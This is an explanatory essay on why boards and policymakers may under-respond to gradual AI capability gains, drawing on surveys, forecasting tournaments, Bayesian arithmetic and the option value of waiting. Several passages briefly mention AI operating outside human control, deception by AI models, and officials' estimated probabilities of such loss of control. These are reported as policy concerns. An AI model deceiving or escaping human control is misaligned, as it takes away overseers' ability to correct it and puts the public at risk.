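# Why boards and policymakers may respond too little to gradual AI progress

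## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence has improved steadily for years, and many observers think company boards and governments have prepared too little for where this leads. A board of directors oversees a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. Policymakers are the legislators, ministers, regulators and officials who make or carry out public policy. Researchers disagree about whether these people respond too little, and those who think so disagree about why. Following AI may take too much time and effort, the conclusions may be unwelcome, or institutions may stop informed people from acting. The arguments draw on economics, psychology, political science and the study of warnings from intelligence agencies, and much of the evidence comes from decisions unrelated to AI.

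Suppose a board meets once a quarter, with AI as one of ten items on its agenda. That is already more regular than most boards, by the count in Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026). Suppose also that the papers for each meeting give one figure, the best score to date on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Based on figures from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, the board would have seen 143 at the end of 2024, then 145, 148, 150, 155, 159 and 162 over the next six quarters. Each rise is small, and the uncertainty range around a single recent model's score is about six points wide, so a director could reasonably attribute any one rise to noise. Together, the rises total about 20 points in eighteen months, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and o3, which OpenAI released two years apart.

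The pace has changed as well. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for older kinds of models. A director who sees only the latest score can't detect this change. A *capability trend* is a sustained rise like this one in what AI systems can do, whether it shows up in repeated tests or in real use.

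### Noticing, believing and acting

The board's response can fail at three stages: noticing, believing and acting. Noticing means seeing the trend and not only the latest reading. A director who skims the AI page, or never compares it with the previous five, fails at this stage. Believing means drawing the conclusion the trend supports, for instance that software will soon do much of the work the company sells. Acting means committing money, people or authority because of that belief.

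Believing takes more than reading a chart correctly, because a test score does not translate directly into effects on a business. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR measures an AI agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert hours, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear success criteria, which most jobs lack, and the human experts who set the times knew less of the background than an employee would. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. So a director may notice the number and have good reason to remain unsure what follows from it.

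Researchers who study intelligence failures make similar distinctions. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a book whose editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, separate cases in which an intelligence service fails to detect and communicate a threat from cases in which policymakers do not act on the warning. Policymakers who fail to act may have disbelieved the warning, or believed it but been unable to do anything. Henry Kissinger's reported complaint, "You warned me, but you did not convince me", describes disbelief. The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman make prioritisation, rather than belief, the middle step. In West's summary of their scheme in *Best In Brief*, leaders must recognise a threat, prioritise it and mobilise against it. But a board can give AI low priority because it doubts the forecast, or because it accepts the forecast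 but has a more urgent problem. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate stage for belief.

*Under-response* is noticing, believing or doing less than the available evidence and the stakes warrant. The political scientist Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, gives the idea a formal version for governments. He takes the benefits of a policy minus its costs, counting both objective effects and people's perceptions of them, and compares the policy that a government enacted with the sufficient and timely response it could have made. Underreaction is the case where

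net utility (actual) − net utility (counterfactual) < 0.

The formula includes the cost of responding, so a government that leaves a real risk alone has not underreacted if every available response would have cost more than it saved. The formula needs care when applied in hindsight, though. A company that declines sensible fire insurance and never has a fire comes out ahead, but it still made a poor decision given what it knew. Maor distinguishes policymakers who underestimate a growing risk from those who estimate it accurately but face constraints inside or outside their organisation. He adds that underreaction need not be irrational, since it may serve the policymakers' own goals.

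### How far a belief should move

*Under-updating* is the part of under-response that lies in belief: moving one's estimate less than the evidence warrants. The usual standard for how far an estimate should move is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then

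odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress will hold its pace for three more years and an 80% chance that it is levelling off. She puts the probability of a clear rise in the next quarter's score at 90% if the pace holds and 60% if progress is levelling off, so a rise has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. One rise takes her odds that the pace will hold from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of 27%. Six rises in a row multiply her original odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which brings them to 2.85, a probability of 74%.

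A second director starts at the same 20% but gives each rise half its proper weight, which in this arithmetic means using the square root of the ratio. After one quarter he is at 23% and the first director is at 27%, a gap nobody would remark on. After six quarters he is at 46% and she is at 74%. A third director, who dismisses every rise as too small to matter, is still at 20%.

The multiplication assumes that each quarter's evidence is independent. If the six rises share one cause, such as a single new training method, they should shift people's odds less than six independent rises would. People who start from different odds, or who disagree about how likely a rise would be during a slowdown, can also apply the rule correctly and end far apart. A small change of mind therefore doesn't prove that someone has under-updated.

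Forecasts recorded in advance provide a better check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests organised by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021 he asked professional superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, how fast AI would improve on two difficult tests, and their estimates were too low. In the follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters again guessed too low, and experts in the field underestimated progress even more. Two contests are a short record, and good forecasters are sometimes wrong. But the participants had been asked directly about AI progress, so inattention cannot explain their errors.

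Belief matters most for *low-probability, high-loss outcomes*, which are unlikely in any given year but would be so damaging that even a small chance of them should weigh heavily in a decision. The simplest measure of that weight is the expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A company with a 1% yearly chance of losing $5 billion has an expected loss of $50 million a year. If AI raises the chance to 3%, the expected loss triples to $150 million. The company could barely tell the two situations apart from experience, because the probability of ten years without an incident is 90% at a 1% yearly chance and still 74% at 3%. A board that waits for an incident before revising its estimate will usually still be waiting after ten years, whichever figure is true.

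### Three explanations and a fourth view

One explanation is *attention cost*, the time and mental effort it takes to find, read and think through information. In economists' models of *rational inattention*, people have limited capacity, so they choose what to attend to and therefore what to remain ignorant of. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes a similar problem in conflict prevention, where existing crises are so urgent that decision makers have little capacity left for places that face only abstract risks.

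Another idea is *motivated reasoning*: people judge evidence less strictly when they welcome its conclusion. On this account, a director who has staked her reputation on a ten-year plan will tend to find flaws in charts that threaten it. Some people go further and practise *information avoidance*, declining free, useful information because it may be unwelcome.

*Institutional friction* means rules, incentives and procedures that delay or block action even when the people involved hold accurate beliefs. The business school IMD sees this problem in boards. It says they are "rarely inattentive", but separate committees look at separate pieces of a problem, and most of their indicators measure what has already happened. For governments, The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, points to the uneven consequences of acting on a warning that does not come true.

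The fourth view is that the response is reasonable. Postponing a costly decision until more is known has value, called the *option value of waiting*, and that value is larger if progress stays slow enough to watch. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two rival positions on the pace of progress. One is that capabilities will improve visibly over years, leaving time to develop safety measures and adapt governance. The other is that AI able to automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks.

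These accounts do not match the three stages one to one. A director who never opened the AI paper may have lacked time or guessed what was in it. A minister who read it and did nothing may have lacked the votes, doubted the forecast or sensibly decided to wait a year. Knowing the stage at which a response stopped narrows the possible causes but does not identify the actual one.

### Why the cause matters in practice

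A clearer briefing is the obvious remedy, and it should help if the problem is inattention. In *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, the Office of Evaluation Sciences asked 192 US federal employees how much they would pay for hypothetical government programmes. When a programme's impact doubled, their valuation rose by only 33%. The office then tested two *decision aids*, which make information easier to compare or use without adding new facts. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. Both made the employees noticeably more responsive to impact. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) attributes part of the weak response to the difficulty of assessing complex inputs, which clearer presentation can ease.

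Presenting information more clearly may do little against motivated reasoning. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2024) found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their prior political attitudes and less on the information in front of them. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) expected more evidence to weaken the influence of politicians' prior attitudes, but it strengthened that influence, according to PoliSciData's summary of the Danish experiment. Politicians do sometimes change their minds. In *How Research Affects Policy*, the leaders of Brazilian municipalities wanted research on early childhood programmes and changed their beliefs when they saw it. The topic may matter, since a mayor has less reason to resist a finding about test scores than one that contradicts a party's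 platform. When people resist a message, who delivers it and what they stand to lose by accepting it probably matter more than how the evidence is laid out.

If the obstacle is a lack of authority or incentives, briefing the board will not help. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in which 67 US city departments had tested small changes to government practice, such as rewording a letter to residents. The departments had adopted 27% of the changes they tested. They adopted 30% of those with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one. Adoption was much more common when the trial had altered a letter or email that the city already sent (67%) than when it had required a new one (12%), and the paper names organisational inertia as a leading explanation. These measures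 were cheap and uncontroversial, and so very different from AI policy. Even so, the cities had evidence from their own departments, and stronger evidence made no detectable difference to adoption. A board in that position needs someone with the power to decide and a budget to draw on, which more evidence will not provide.

### Boards and policymakers differ

Much of this evidence comes from government and may not apply to boards, partly because their duties differ. Directors are responsible for one company and can leave it to the law to deal with harms to outsiders, whereas policymakers answer to a public that includes those outsiders. A board that is doing its job properly may therefore give little weight to a risk to society at large.

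Decision-makers also have different time horizons. Politicians work towards the next election, while civil servants may stay in their jobs through several. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites a study of 400 senior executives in which 64% of major firms planned no more than five years ahead and only 1.2% looked beyond a decade. Five years is longer than many electoral terms, but short for a risk whose worst effects may come later.

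Directors serve part-time, meet periodically and depend heavily on the information management chooses to present (Jørgensen, 2026, *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*). Directors of US public companies told the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024) that they spend an average of 242 hours a year on board work, which is about six working weeks to cover everything the company does. But they can directly question the people who run the company, and at a company that builds AI, those people know things that no outsider does.

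Policymakers have staff and can compel disclosure by law, but they mostly see the technology they regulate from outside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopts the term "evidence dilemma" for their position, in which they must often weigh benefits and risks before a large body of scientific evidence exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both underestimating fast-emerging capabilities and overreacting to advances that never reach practical use as possible errors.

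Policymakers also differ from one another. The Danish politicians had to face voters, but the federal employees who priced hypothetical programmes did not. We can learn little about company directors from a finding that elected officials interpret evidence to favour their party's position. A director has no party to defend, but she may have hired the chief executive whose forecasts she is reading.

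## What boards and policymakers have noticed, believed and done

Since 2022, consultancies, trade bodies and researchers have questioned a few thousand directors, executives and officials about AI, and most large US companies have started to mention it in their annual reports. There is plenty of evidence on whether boards and policymakers have discussed AI, but much less on what directors expect it to become able to do. The most useful evidence on action compares what people did with what they said was needed.

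### AI as a subject and AI as a trend

Few large companies still overlook AI as a subject. US public companies must list their material risks in an annual report to the securities regulator. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI among these risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board (2026), a business membership organisation. In a survey reported by CIO Dive, 60% of Fortune 500 chief executives ranked AI as the leading risk to their industry, seven percentage points more than at the end of 2025. Geopolitical instability and cyber risks came one point behind, so the executives could evidently name more than one leading risk.

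Companies can easily name a risk in their filings, and their lawyers have a reason to do it, because shareholders may sue over a danger the company didn't disclose. The risks that companies name are also fairly narrow. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) breaks down the filings available by mid-August 2025, when 72% of companies reported AI risks. Harm to reputation was the most common, cited by 38% of companies, including 45 that worried AI projects would fail to deliver and 42 that worried about mistakes by AI that deals with customers. Cybersecurity was cited by 20%, and smaller numbers cited regulation, intellectual property and privacy. Most of these are dangers of AI as companies and attackers already use it, and a company could list them all without expecting AI to improve.

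Boards have also been spending more time on AI. In Deloitte's 2025 survey of directors and executives, 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous round. Another 19% said their board discussed it once a year, and 17% said it came up at every meeting. These figures come from a summary in *Governance of AI*, by Marks, Abrash and Probst, which doesn't give the number of respondents. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* from NACD, the US association of corporate directors, more than 62% of directors said their boards set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. Protiviti, a consulting firm, and BoardProspects, a recruitment marketplace for directors, surveyed 772 directors and executives worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting. Deloitte's comparison with its own earlier round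 is better evidence of growing attention than the difference between its 17% and Protiviti's 26%, because the two firms surveyed different people.

A board can discuss AI often and still miss the trend. A board that checked the Epoch scores in the imaginary board papers every quarter in 2025 would have seen rises of 2, 3, 2 and 5 points, each small enough to pass for noise. A board that checked only at the end of each year would have spent less time on AI but seen the trend more clearly, as a single rise of 12 points that is much harder to dismiss. None of the agenda surveys distinguishes a board that compares this year's systems with last year's from one that hears an update on the company's chatbot.

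The surveys may also overstate how attentive boards are. ISS, which advises investors on shareholder votes, reviewed the public disclosures of 3,048 US companies for *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) and found that only 8% disclosed any board-level oversight of AI, far below NACD's 62%. Part of the difference must come from boards that discuss AI without telling shareholders, and part probably comes from who answers surveys, since a director with no interest in AI has little reason to complete a questionnaire mostly about AI, like Protiviti's.

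Several of these organisations also earn money from boards. Protiviti sells advice on AI and risk, and its partner helps companies find directors, so both gain if boards conclude that they should do more. That is a reason to be careful with how they interpret their counts, though not to disbelieve the counts themselves. Protiviti found that 63% of organisations reporting high returns from AI discuss it at every board meeting, against 13% of those reporting low returns, and recommends making AI a standing agenda item. But the high returns could easily be causing the discussion, because a company whose AI projects make money has more to talk about. The respondents also rated their own returns.

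### What directors believe

Directors admit that their boards know too little about AI. The *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) by PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, asked about 600 directors of US public companies to choose up to three skills that their board needed to strengthen, and 71% chose AI. Two-thirds of Deloitte's respondents said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous round. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that boards expect keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies to be their most significant challenge. Boards also think poorly of the information behind their companies' AI strategies, according to PwC findings reported in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026).

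None of this measures what directors think will happen. We can't tell from a director's understanding of language models whether they expect progress to stop next year or expect the models to replace half the staff by 2030. To find under-updating, a researcher would need directors' estimates of future capability, ideally from the same people at several dates, and would have to compare the changes in those estimates with the evidence that arrived in between.

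Most survey questions are about using AI rather than how its capabilities may advance. PwC asked directors which AI risks most concerned them as overseers. Cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property was chosen by 69%, large investments without clear returns by 44%, and staff relying on AI so much that human judgment weakens by 35%. Protiviti's *AI Oversight* (2026) sorts organisations into five stages of "maturity", from those with no AI strategy to those whose business AI has transformed, and 57% of respondents put theirs in the first two. An organisation could reach the fifth stage without anyone on its board asking what AI will be able to do in three years. Corporate Board Member's *How Boards Are Rethinking Risk, Data And AI* also measures adoption. It reports that 3% of boards have embedded AI extensively in their risk oversight, meaning that they use AI as a tool to help oversee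 other risks.

The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice* reports a survey of 130 executives responsible for governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship, mostly at US public companies. Three-quarters expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years, and 80% expected lasting productivity gains across the economy. Executives with these expectations were not ignoring where AI is heading.

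When the same executives named the AI risks that mattered most to their own companies, however, 58% chose cybersecurity and data breaches. Workforce risks ranked much lower, according to Morrison's (2026) summary of the report in *AI Governance*. The two answers need not conflict, since an executive may expect most of the disruption to happen elsewhere or may see a smaller payroll as a saving. But they show that a general forecast about AI is a poor guide to what someone expects for their own company. The executives' expectations also can't stand in for those of their boards, because the executives aren't directors and only 23% of them called their boards highly fluent in AI.

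### What officials believe

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that questioned officials more directly. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, invited 350 national security practitioners to take it between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 111 completed it. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The survey asked when AI would reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which the report calls "AGI-like" (for artificial general intelligence). The median best guess was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected such systems by 2035. The median date for systems far beyond human level was 2038, though twenty respondents thought AI would never reach that level.

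The report describes these dates as close to professional forecasters', so the respondents do not seem to lag behind informed opinion. They also took the dangers seriously. When they ranked AI threats to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51% included automated disinformation. Weaknesses in the security of AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI tied for third at 39%.

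Their probabilities are harder to interpret. The median estimate that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Most respondents put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 below 5%, and about a quarter put it at 10% or more. These answers are consistent only if most losses of control would do less damage than such a catastrophe, or if respondents understood "outside human control" loosely. The answers show serious concern, but the exact values are not reliable.

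The sample also leans towards people who already care about AI. The institute recruited through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample isn't representative and may contain too many people who regard AI as an important policy issue.

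Nearly all of these specialists who commented on the pace of AI progress thought the national security community underestimates it. One wrote, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." These comments describe a failure of belief, and they come from people who know the institutions well. But the respondents were answering a question about the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, and people asked to name a gap will usually name one. Some also thought leaders expect too much of current systems and underestimate how hard it is to fit them into military equipment.

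The evidence on elected politicians comes mostly from their public statements. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, tried to cover all of Congress. It used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took AGI. Roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, scored high, with no clear difference between the parties. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members. The high-scoring members did not share one view of policy, and about a third of them talked only or mainly about losing a race with China.

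The count is rough. The author checked many of the quotations and found very few errors, but describes the scores as noisy, and no team of human coders scored the same statements for comparison. If the search missed a speech, the member who gave it would look less interested than she is, so the true number could well be higher. The scoring may also err upwards, since at least one member made the list based on very few statements. In the comments, a reader who works in policy raised the more basic objection that public statements are not beliefs, and that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. A member may also worry about AGI a great deal but say nothing because she doesn't expect the subject to win votes.

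An older survey shows that officials' views can move quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials of US counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. The share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans, whose party is usually suspicious of regulation. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT's release, and they don't test whether officials' views changed by the right amount.

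About half of the same officials (52%) said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they were. Most (57%) also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Officials who don't expect to make decisions about AI have little reason to study it, so some of this ignorance may have been sensible at the time.

### What they have done

PwC's survey of directors provides the most direct comparison between what boards say they need and what they do. AI was the skill directors most often wanted to strengthen, yet only 27% rated specialised expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, as very important in choosing their next director. Far more (81%) rated fit with the board's culture and ways of working as very important. Fifty-five percent wanted at least one colleague replaced. Of these, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from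 21% in 2025, but only 36% said their boards considered skill gaps when planning succession.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because directors who think expertise is fairly important are not counted among those who call it "very important". A board may also prefer to learn about AI without giving one of its few seats to a specialist. Among the companies in The Conference Board's survey, 67% said their boards were building knowledge of AI through discussion at ordinary meetings, 49% through briefings by management or experts, and 42% through outside advisers. In Deloitte's survey, 59% of directors had tried to learn more on their own. PwC found that 40% of directors use AI in their oversight work.

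Boards can change their membership when they want to. The Conference Board reports that between 2021 and 2025, disclosed technology expertise among S&P 500 directors rose from 20% to 51%, and cybersecurity expertise from 15% to 27%. AI expertise rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%. The announcement is unclear about whether these are shares of directors or of companies. ISS found at least one director with AI skills at 16% of the companies it examined, which is easier to reconcile with a share of directors. If 2.7% of directors had AI expertise and were spread at random over boards of eleven, about a quarter of boards would have at least one. On either reading, most boards disclose no AI expert, although some of the new technology specialists presumably know a good deal about AI.

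Companies have modest near-term plans to build AI expertise. In The Conference Board's survey, 26% of executives said their company would focus on AI education for the board or AI training, and 21% planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. Lack of time may hold boards back as much as lack of skill. Corporate Compliance Insights' *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) summarises answers from more than 500 senior executives, who named directors' bandwidth and the pace of change as the leading constraints on boards.

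Companies have done more about their own use of AI. In The Conference Board's survey, 63% had company-wide AI principles or an AI governance framework, and 52% had a central AI council or committee. ISS found a disclosed AI policy at only 9% of companies, but its sample includes many smaller firms, and a company can have a policy without publishing it. In Deloitte's survey, 53% of respondents felt their organisation needed to adopt AI faster. So a board can be very active on AI while doing nothing about what more capable systems would mean for its business.

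Something similar is true of the US government. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of the national security practitioners named speed of response and 48% named laws and regulations. Several wrote that no framework exists for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control. Members of Congress introduced bills on military AI in 2026, but the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". People who mainly fear falling behind China could call this forceful response to AI progress proportionate, but those more worried about losing control of AI would call it inadequate or even harmful.

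One way around this disagreement is to compare the practitioners' estimates of the risk with the limits they set themselves. Of the 56 who gave both figures, 45% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in a higher range than the maximum they thought society should accept, and another 16% put it in the same range. Together they make up the report's figure of 61% who rated the risk at or above their limit. The 45% is the safer figure, because people who chose the same range for both may have thought the risk was below their limit. Half the sample is missing from the comparison, partly because many respondents were too uncertain to name a limit.

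Some people who want stronger action also keep quiet about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 93% of the 42 respondents who anonymously answered the cybersecurity questions favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cybersecurity risks, but that such agreement has not produced broad public calls for regulation.

### Where the gap appears

The clearest gap on record is between what boards and policymakers believe and what they do. Directors say their boards need AI skills but give those skills little weight in recruitment, and national security specialists describe dangers for which they say the government has no procedure. These comparisons measure people against their own stated judgments, so they do not depend on any view of how fast AI will progress.

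Boards and policymakers have become more aware of AI, at least as a subject. Hardly anyone has asked directors whether they have noticed the trend in AI capabilities or believe it will continue, so neither is known. There is more reason to suspect that policymakers don't believe it will continue, given the silence in much of Congress and what specialists write about their colleagues, but neither of these measures belief.

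Doubt about whether boards need AI expertise could also explain some of their inaction. A director can tick "AI" on a list of skills without giving anything up, but choosing an AI specialist for a seat means passing over a candidate the board already likes. Directors who do only the first may not have believed very firmly that they needed the skill. Or they may believe it and have judged, perhaps correctly, that a board seat is a poor way to get it.

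## The case that the response is reasonable

A board that gives its open seat to a generalist, or a legislature that leaves an AI bill until next year, may be right. Defenders of such choices argue that AI will change the economy slowly however fast it improves, that governments do react once a danger becomes visible, and that some costly decisions go better a year later. All three arguments assume that people will see trouble coming early enough to act. Forecasts recorded since 2022 give some idea of whether they would.

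### Adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They argue that a new AI method has little economic effect until somebody builds a product with it, people choose to use the product, and organisations change how they work to suit it, so a better model speeds up only the start of that process.

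Electrification is the main precedent for those who consider the response reasonable. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity still hardly showed in productivity figures. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners had redesigned buildings, jobs and hiring around production lines.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Hospitals that have experienced such a failure have good reason to be slow to adopt the next product. Even in ordinary office work, people used generative AI little at first.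 By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used it, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

A director who accepts all this can read the Epoch scores correctly, expect them to keep rising, and still see no emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor think capabilities will probably keep increasing. When interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, a post in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, described the reaction as strange, since the thesis had never depended on models being bad. A new record on a test is therefore no evidence against the thesis. Evidence against it would have to show people using AI much more, and much sooner, than past technologies would suggest.

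Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of organisations that have adopted AI at 88%, though an organisation can adopt AI and still use it very little. Revenue is a better measure of use, because customers rarely multiply their spending on something they don't use. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of leading AI developers rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later, a 4.8-fold increase. Revenue at that level is still only about a thousandth of US economic output, which fits the claim that effects so far are small. If it grew at the same rate for two more years, it would reach $700 billion, and progress would be much harder to call slow.

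The argument from adoption also leaves out deliberate misuse. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to reorganise. They still oppose restricting what AI companies may release, because competitors can match the best models within months, so a ban would gain little time. They would rather governments invested in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials.

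But the best-known sceptics of drastic action still think that governments are doing too little. They call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and blame a US policymaking process that has accumulated veto points for decades. Their argument would justify a legislature in declining to treat AI as an emergency, but not in doing nothing.

### Signs that people do react

In late 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting and policy, noted that many stories about AI catastrophe take it for granted that society will barely notice the danger until it is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, had claimed there would never be a "fire alarm", an event that made it socially acceptable to act on the risk.

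Barnett noted that within about a year of ChatGPT's release, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading AI scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction. AI had done little harm by then and had barely affected the economy. Barnett reasoned that if people responded this much to a danger that lay mostly in the future, they would respond more as systems grew stronger and their failures became concrete. He estimated a 60% to 90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception by AI models. He worried more about hasty, badly designed regulation than about a lack of regulation.

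The record since then is mixed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Writing in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. They mentioned rumours of an executive order on evaluating models before release, and in June 2026 an order called for a voluntary framework for such evaluations. Barnett's deadline is eight years away, so he could easily be right. But his argument depends on AI improving gradually, so that regulators can learn from one model's failures before a more dangerous model arrives.

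Some boards may even be overreacting. In March 2026, the consulting firm BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors, about three-quarters of them from private companies, for *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026). More than a third of the chief executives thought their boards overestimated what AI can replace, and about 60% thought their boards were rushing AI transformation. When asked what they wished their boards would do differently, more than half of the chief executives wanted them to better understand the gap between hype and reality.

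Chief executives have a stake in how they judge their boards, because a board that presses for results makes their jobs harder. They believed that AI returns determined 35% of their performance reviews, while directors put the share at 27%. BCG suggests that directors are impatient because they know too little about AI, since those unsure of their own AI knowledge were more likely to say their company was moving too slowly. But that comparison seems to rest on five or six people, because only about 2% of the directors described themselves as uncertain.

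The finding is still evidence against any claim that boards are simply ignoring AI. But "AI transformation" means using more AI in the business, and a board can overestimate this year's systems while underestimating those three years away.

### What a year's delay is worth

Even a board that takes a danger seriously may do better to wait. Suppose a $10 million precaution would prevent a $2 billion loss that has a 1% chance of happening. Without the precaution, the expected loss is $20 million, so paying now is better than never paying. But the board could wait a year, find out whether the danger is real, and pay only if it is.

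In 99 cases out of 100, the board that waits pays nothing. In the remaining case it pays 10, and because it started late, the precaution protects the company less. If the delay forfeits 30% of the protection, the company also loses 600, so

expected cost of waiting = 0.01 × (10 + 600) = 6.1.

Waiting is better than acting now, and the option to wait is worth 3.9, the difference between 10 and 6.1. If the delay forfeits 60% of the protection, the company loses 1,200 and

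expected cost of waiting = 0.01 × (10 + 1,200) = 12.1,

so the board should act now. The two choices cost the same when a year's delay forfeits 49.5% of the protection.

These sums understate the cost of waiting, because they assume that the board learns the truth within the year. Suppose instead that a real danger gives a recognisable warning with probability *s*, and that a board which sees no warning does nothing. If waiting forfeits 30% of the protection, it costs 20 − 13.9*s*, which is less than the cost of acting now only if *s* is above 72%. If *s* is 50%, waiting costs 13.05, and the board would do better to pay the 10 at the start.

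The answer also depends heavily on the 1% estimate. At 2%, waiting costs 12.2 even when it forfeits only 30% of the protection. A director who still believes 1% when the evidence supports 2% will wait when she should act, though every step of her reasoning will look prudent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any such number into the calculation. They argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are based on neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, and that forecasters' figures can differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer measures that help whichever view of AI is right, such as early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Several of these would raise *s*, the chance of seeing a danger in time. A government gains almost nothing by waiting if it isn't watching for danger, so one that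 wants to justify delay by its option value should already be paying for these measures.

### What forecasters expected

A 2022 forecasting tournament gives some evidence of how early anyone could have seen recent AI progress coming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

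Superforecasters and domain experts both greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three others, about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

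Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This result covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and carbon capture, and the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The result therefore doesn't establish that extending the trend would have beaten the forecasters on AI, but it suggests that expert judgment added little to a trend line over a few years.

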